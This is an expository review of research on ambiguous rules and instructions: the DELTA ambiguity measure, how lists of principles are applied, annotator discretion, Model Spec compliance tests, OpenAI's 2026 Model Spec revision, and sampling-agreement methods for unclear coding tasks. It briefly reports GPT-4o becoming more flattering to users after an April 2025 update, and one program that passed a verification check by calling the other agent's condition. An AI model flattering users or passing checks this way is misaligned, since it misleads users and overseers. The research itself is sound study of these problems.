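A panel can fail to reach a clear verdict because its members disagree or because none of them can tell what the rule requires. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, include both in a measure called DELTA. Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater who answers yes and then no gets a value of 1, and one who answers no and then yes gets 0. Giving the same answer to both questions counts as undecided, with a value of 0.5. If x is the average value across raters, then

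score for a case = 4x(1 − x),

and a policy's DELTA score is the average over all the cases. The chance that two randomly drawn verdicts conflict is 2x(1 − x), which is at most 1/2, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

The score is the sum of two parts, one from undecided raters and one from differences between raters. The table gives this breakdown for panels of ten.

| Ten raters | x | Part from indecision | Part from differences | Score |
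|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say "permitted" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 say "permitted", 3 say "prohibited" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 say "permitted", 6 are undecided | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 5 say "permitted", 5 say "prohibited" | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All are undecided | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two panels can have the same score for different reasons, which may call for different remedies. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which extra context helped people who were unsure and discussion helped people who disagreed.

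Recruiting raters for every draft of a policy would be expensive, so Dong and colleagues also had a language model play raters in opposing roles, such as a university administrator and a student activist. They compared the model's judgments with human judgments of 20 university speech policies, which ranged from vague promises of a welcoming environment to a precise legal test for incitement. The 20 cases came from real campus disputes. For each policy, 30 American adults, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, gave verdicts.

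The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With a correlation of that size, about two-thirds of pairs are typically in the same order. This is useful for a first draft but weak support for a close decision, and the result comes from only one subject. Simulated panels still did better than a model that rated each policy's ambiguity directly and a measure of how concrete the policy's words were.

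DELTA scores also depend on the chosen cases and raters. A policy tested on easy cases will look clear, so scores can be compared only when the same kind of panel applied the policies to the same cases.

Politicians sometimes defend vague wording because it lets people with different aims support the same text. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. They scored each statement's appeal across two opposing groups by its support in the group that liked it less. Vaguer statements didn't win broader support. In a British experiment with AI-written compromise statements, fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer ones, more were neutral or agreed slightly, and opposition changed little. Both results rely on ambiguity scores from simulated raters and may reflect other differences between the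 statements, such as length. They concern public discussions, so vagueness may still help negotiators who need to reach an agreement by a deadline.

### From principles to a decision

Several principles can apply to one response, and a list doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose the principles are accuracy, brevity and warmth. Answer A is more accurate, while answer B is briefer and warmer. A majority vote among the principles selects B, but following only the most important principle selects A if that principle is accuracy.

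In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of *executor*, the procedure that applies a list of principles, matters. Language models proposed principles that might explain which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and the researchers selected lists of up to 30. They then applied each list to new pairs of answers. One executor took a majority vote of the principles, and another was a language model that read the whole list and chose an answer. The two agreed 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

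Removing weak principles and rewriting unclear ones raised this to 78.4%. It also raised the majority vote's accuracy in predicting people's preferences from 60.7% to 64.6%, almost level with the language model's 65.5%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model had done better on the original list partly because it filled gaps in the written principles with its own preferences.

Even a single principle could be unclear. When two different models both thought that a principle applied, they agreed about which answer it favored roughly 73% of the time. But when the same model judged the same principle twice, it agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time. Only about 8 points of the disagreement between models are therefore beyond what repeated runs of one model produce. (More consistent runs wouldn't prove that a principle was clear, since samples from one model share its habits.)

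*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls this room for choice *discretion*. Annotators, the people or models who decide which of two responses is better, have this discretion. In the paper's example, the developer has approved principles that favor accuracy and reducing anxiety, and a user feels tired and can't concentrate. An annotator who puts accuracy first might prefer a response that lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumor as possible causes, while one who cares most about reducing anxiety might prefer a reassuring response that recommends sleep.

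Annotators have discretion, as judges in court do, but judges follow precedents and higher courts can correct them. An annotator usually records a choice without a reason, and training can spread the effects of that choice across millions of conversations. In two datasets of human judgments about safety, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on these judgments could closely match how people prioritized the principles, but language models trained with reward models didn't necessarily do so. So even after a developer settles how annotators should weigh two principles, the developer still has to check that the final model weighs them the same way.

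### Unclear rules and disobeyed rules

A model may fail a test because it doesn't follow a clear rule or because the rule doesn't describe what its author wanted. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found both problems when it tested 16 models against 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each rule. At a minimum, a company's models should follow its rules as judged by its own model. Anthropic's models did so 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad responses, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research project that predates the models tested.

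One of OpenAI's rules limited most refusals to a sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. The judges found this easy to apply. In one example, all of them accepted GPT-4.1's refusal and rejected the longer ones from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's rules didn't apply to those two models, but the unanimous verdicts suggest that the rule was clear. OpenAI's own GPT-4o violated the Model Spec more plainly in April 2025, when an update made it flatter users more. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals.

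Most models also did badly on a rule about preventing imminent harm. The rule required them to admit their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, the judges rejected several responses for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. The judges followed the wording, but it excluded a response that the rule's author presumably wanted.

| Judges' verdict on a response | Did the rule's author want that response? | Likely problem |
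|---|---|---|
| All reject it | No | The model disobeyed a clear rule (flattery) |
| All reject it | Yes | The rule is misspecified (CPR) |
| They disagree | Yes or no | The rule is unclear (the science curriculum) |

A compliance rate alone can't distinguish the first two rows. That requires some information about what the author wanted, which OpenAI included in its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt has a short, human-checked rubric explaining what compliance means in that case. For example, a developer sets up a bot that may reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Three haiku would please the user, but only one complies under the rubric.

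A grading model reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric. Because the grader has the intended reading, more of the failures should come from the model's behavior and fewer from unclear wording. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87%. The test could easily miss a serious gap because it averages fewer than three prompts per clause, most of them simple, and doesn't weight them by importance.

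Grading every response twice, with and without the rubric, would measure how much the text conveys on its own. If the verdict changes when the rubric is missing, the wording alone didn't convey the intended reading to that grader. Guo and Wolfe mention that rubrics could help check whether models interpret the Model Spec as intended, but leave this for later work.

### Leaving rules open on purpose

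In October 2026, OpenAI made part of its rulebook less detailed. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups its rules under five values: following people's intent, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. The new version also drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds sections on context, oversight and human agency, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar overall. The strictest prohibitions are the same, and OpenAI's rules still take priority over developers' and users' instructions.

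A model that understands a rule's purpose can sometimes choose a better response than the wording calls for. For example, one rule was written to settle in advance how a model should act in an emergency, but it led judges to reject CPR instructions that could save a life. Lawmakers similarly use broad standards because they can't foresee every case or new technology.

Some detailed rules also become unnecessary. The Model Spec once told models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but OpenAI reports that newer models learn to do this during training. Removing such a rule enlarges the compliant set without making the model worse.

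The case against openness is that judgment doesn't settle questions of value. OpenAI made this argument itself in March 2026, seven months before the revision. A very capable model can solve a math problem without detailed rules because the answer is objectively right or wrong, but no amount of intelligence can determine how much risk is acceptable for the sake of a user's freedom. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make all such decisions and the public would have no text to criticize. OpenAI added that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models become more capable and act more independently.

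The experiments support part of this argument. Interpreters often disagree about broad principles, and different ways of combining the same principles lead to different decisions. He et al. accept that ambiguity can be useful, but point out that legal systems have courts, precedents and agencies to control how people use it. Training methods based on a constitution have few equivalents. A developer that replaces rules with values therefore gives more influence to whatever determines the model's judgment, including its training data and the annotators' habits.

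Well-chosen examples could reduce this influence by showing how to resolve conflicts between values. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples don't do this. In those examples, several considerations point to the same answer, so they give little guidance when values conflict. Similarly, CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end don't show whether the goal is to get the coin or to reach the end.

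The revision does include guidance on how a model should use its judgment. It leaves the decision to the user but doesn't specify what the model should advise. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision.

The 2025 stress test used an earlier Model Spec, so its results don't show whether the revision increased disagreement. To test this, researchers could have the same panel judge the same cases under the old and new texts. They could report the results separately for style, safety and actions that are hard to undo, because more disagreement about style might do no harm, while a small increase for actions that are hard to undo could matter a great deal.

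Such a comparison would still miss some changes. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, which they couldn't do before. Every interpreter might understand the new rule the same way, so its entropy and DELTA score could both be zero, even though it permits behavior that the old rule excluded.

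## Does agreement between answers show that an instruction is clear?

When an instruction asks for code, one can look for gaps in it without asking anyone to judge whether it is clear. A common method is to generate many programs from the same instruction with one model, run them on the same test inputs, and group the programs whose outputs match. Several groups count as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous, and a single group as a sign that it is clear.

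### Grouping programs by what they do

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) assumed in *ClarifyGPT* that the programs a model writes for a clear request will behave alike, even if their code differs, while those it writes for an unclear request will behave differently. Their tool has a language model write some test inputs, then creates many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The tool groups programs that give the same outputs on these inputs. If there are several groups, the model compares one program from each and writes questions for the user about the differences.

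The tool flagged 140 of 427 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Ten people answered its questions, and GPT-4's share of correct programs on the benchmark rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. These people could see test cases with the expected outputs, so they probably knew what they wanted more precisely than most users do.

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that rewrites unclear instructions. In one example, the instruction asks for a program that swaps the case of all letters and replaces all vowels. In 90% of samples, DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of the consonants only. In the other 10%, it swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels, a split with an entropy of 0.47 bits. A worked example in the instruction showed that the rarer behavior was the intended one, so a majority vote would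 have picked the wrong one. SpecFix kept the programs that matched the worked example and reworded the instruction to favor their behavior, after which every program was correct.

### Many samples, one reading

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether unclear instructions produce several groups of programs. One MBPP task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. For the list 3, 7.5, "pear", the answer could be 7.5, or 3 if only whole numbers count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of either kind, but the task's hidden tests required the largest whole number. All the programs form one group, so ClarifyGPT would not ask the user anything.

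The instruction allows both readings. In this study, a reading is "wrong" if it fails the task's tests, which stand in for what the user wanted.

To study many such cases, Richter and Papadakis used flawed versions of 378 MBPP tasks. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had made these for *When Prompts Go Wrong* by asking GPT-4 to write an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version of each task. For a task about the volume of a triangular prism, the ambiguous version described the prism as a three-sided form stretched across a distance. The incomplete version left out the word "triangular", and the contradictory one mixed a request for code with a request for a formula in words. Five researchers checked whether each rewrite was realistic and had the intended flaw, and the team corrected those that failed.

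Three models then wrote ten programs for each flawed task. The table shows the share of tasks for which all ten programs behaved identically on the benchmark's test inputs.

| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3% | 56.1% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 50.3% | 57.4% |

With 25 programs per task, the shares ranged from 23.8% to 61.6%.

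The programs can all follow the same reading of an instruction and still be wrong. On 23% to 55% of the flawed tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs shared the same wrong behavior. This also happened with the original instructions, on 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks, at least 3% of HumanEval tasks (another set of short Python problems), and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks (programming-contest problems).

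Unclear instructions probably don't explain most of the LiveCodeBench failures. These problems are hard, and a model can make the same mistake every time even if the text is clear. Deleting a requirement from a problem also barely changed how often the models settled on a wrong behavior.

The deletions may not have left much unspecified. Akli, Cordy and colleagues, who made these versions, point out in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) that contest problems repeat the same information in the description, the constraints and the examples. One problem asks for the smallest possible total of n different positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to k. Without the words "different positive", there would be no smallest total, because the numbers could be negative. But the text still includes an example with n = 5, k = 4 and the answer 18, from which a reader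 can work out the missing condition.

The groups also depend on the test inputs. On the list 3, 7, "pear", both readings of "largest value" give 7, so programs that behave differently on other lists would end up in the same group. A language model often writes the inputs. When Richter and Papadakis used model-written inputs to test Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, the measured rate of wrong agreement rose by 3% to 14% on most of the flawed benchmarks but fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

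### How many identical samples are enough?

If a model produces some second behavior with probability ε each time, k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^k, as in the bound for random examples. With ε = 10%, ten samples miss it 35% of the time. To bring this chance down to δ, one needs

k = ⌈ln δ / ln(1 − ε)⌉

samples, where the brackets mean rounding up. For δ = 5% and ε = 10%, this is 2.996 / 0.105 = 28.4, so 29 samples. If all 29 behave alike, we can be 95% confident that every other behavior together makes up less than 10% of the model's answers.

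We can also solve the formula for ε. With the same confidence, ten identical samples show only that other behaviors make up less than 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The bound is 11% for 25 samples and 1% for 300, the same as for the 300 runs without cheating. Richter and Papadakis estimate that ten samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks cost $13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that 300 samples for each task cost over $391.

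The bound applies only to what the model will write, however many samples we take. If 300 programs all return the largest number of either kind, we learn that the model almost never writes the other version, but the instruction still allows it.

Agreement also depends on the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Near a temperature of zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so nearly any instruction would look clear. In Richter and Papadakis's tests on the original MBPP tasks, raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the rate of wrong agreement from 15.1% to 10.3% on the same instructions.

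One way to separate the instruction's effect from the model's habits is to delete the sentence meant to settle a question and sample again. If the programs agree just as often without it, their agreement isn't evidence that the sentence was clear. In a study of database code, Grynets and colleagues compared agreement with and without a whole specification and found almost no change.

### Asking different models

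Using several models removes the effect of tendencies specific to one model, but not of those they share. Software engineers met the same problem with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Engineers use this method hoping that the teams will make different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch program from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

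In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They tested 48 versions, written by five agent systems in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of these shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

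Other tests find that different models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

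Choosing models from different families seems to help only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same one 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%, and with 0.26, to 3.3%. Those were the average correlations within and across families when the researchers estimated each model's judgment from its internal activity. The measured rate of shared error was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second way of estimating the judgments, it was slightly higher across families.

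Shared training data is a likely reason that different models misread an instruction in the same way. If most published code for finding a maximum accepts any kind of number, models trained on that code will tend to read "largest value" as "largest number", whichever company trained them. People who learned from the same textbooks can share a misreading for the same reason. Ron and colleagues say their experiment couldn't rule out overlapping training data as a cause of the shared failures.

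A shared habit still provides some information, because it often matches what people usually mean. Mu and colleagues give the example of an unclear request to sort a list that doesn't specify ascending or descending order. Most models would probably choose ascending order every time, and most users would be satisfied. The method fails for users who wanted descending order, because they are never asked which order they want.

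### Two agents formalize the same text

Comparing programs on test inputs can miss small differences. If one program accepts patients older than 18 and another accepts patients who are at least 18, they differ only for patients who are exactly 18. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) avoids this problem by using the verifier built into the Dafny language to compare two readings of an instruction on every possible input.

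The texts were eligibility rules from 96 clinical trials. One agent, the specifier, reads the rules and turns the numerical ones into a formal condition, such as a minimum age. A second agent, the implementer, reads the same text separately and writes a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. The implementer receives the names and types of the specifier's variables, but not the limits. Dafny then tries to prove that the program and the condition always give the same answer.

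In an earlier version, both agents received the same ready-made list of facts, and verification succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. That agreement says nothing about the text, because neither agent had to interpret it. The results were very different once each agent had to read the text for itself:

| Specifier | Implementer | Verified | One agent missed a limit | Contradictory limits |
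|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Maji also checked whether the successes were meaningful. It looked for programs that called the specifier's condition instead of making their own decision and found one, which lowers the 14.3% in the table to 13.2%. It also ran mutation checks on the agreed conditions, for example by shifting a limit. All 54 conditions that the two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed on passed. In another pairing, one agreed condition was so strict that no patient could meet it.

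Every pairing read the same 96 documents, so the clarity of the text can't explain why agreement ranged from 13% to 59%. Much of the disagreement came from the models. GPT-4.1-nano missed many limits as an implementer, and in one trial the two agents derived opposite age rules, "at least 18" and "under 18". Maji's instructions also encouraged disagreement, because they had the specifier read literally and the implementer infer what the trial's designers intended.

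A score for agreement on whole documents also falls as the number of limits in each document grows. If two agents have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each limit, they agree on both limits in a pair 81% of the time and on all limits in a set of eight 43% of the time. Agreement between two copies of GPT-4.1-mini fell from 78.6% for documents with one to three limits to 15.4% for those with eight or more.

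So neither agreement nor disagreement between answers proves whether a text is clear. The method does provide a list of specific conflicts, such as "over 18" versus "at least 18", which a person can check against the text.

### Methods that don't wait for disagreement

The most direct alternative is to ask a model whether an instruction is clear, but the models in the available tests did this badly. Larbi and colleagues gave seven models equal numbers of original and flawed tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the best model scored below 0.5, and the models' explanations of the flaws were nearly always vague or irrelevant. When Jia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find and fix ambiguities by itself, it rewrote 83% of the tasks in an extended version of MBPP, and its share of correct programs fell from 78.2% to 76.0%. Newer models may do better.

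A more specific request is to ask for two programs that both fit the instruction but give different outputs on some input. A model that always defaults to "largest number" might still write the whole-number version when asked for a rival reading. Running both programs then confirms that they differ and identifies an input where they do. Someone still has to judge whether the instruction allows both readings, because a model told to find a second one may invent something implausible. Richter and Papadakis recommend looking for more varied samples but didn't test a method for doing so.

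Worked examples can reveal errors even when the sampled programs agree. In another of Jia and colleagues' tasks, a program had to delete "repeating" connections from a network. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept one copy of each repeated connection, so their entropy was zero. But the instruction included an example in which every copy was deleted, and all 20 programs failed it. In a test with GPT-4o on HumanEval tasks, using SpecFix only to reduce entropy raised the share of correct programs by 0.9%, while using it only to match the examples raised it by 4.2%. Doing both raised it by 6.8%, from 82.0% to 87.6%.

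Many instructions have no examples, so the missing information has to come from the user, and what the user supplies depends partly on the questions asked. Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations on the ambiguous MBPP tasks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the programs, and a language model that was given the intended behavior played the user. The share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% that GPT-4.1-mini achieved with the original instructions. On 23.0% of tasks, the first ten programs all shared one wrong behavior, so the user got no question. By the end of the conversations, the programs shared one wrong behavior on 48.7% of tasks, which accounts for all the remaining failures.

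Some of the questions were about the wrong thing because they came from differences between the model's own programs. If two programs share a basic misunderstanding and differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists. Training a model to ask questions may not solve this. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) describes ClarifyCoder, which fine-tunes models on artificial examples of unclear requests. According to Richter and Papadakis, those examples come from ClarifyGPT's strategy, so the trained model could learn the same problem.

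TiCoder's questions about distinguishing inputs have this limitation too, because they require candidate programs that disagree. A tool could instead show the user a few unusual inputs and their outputs even when every program agrees. A user who wanted the largest whole number would see that 7.5 is the wrong answer for the list 3, 7.5, "pear". This can work even if the tool hasn't identified the second reading, as long as it shows a list whose largest number is a decimal.
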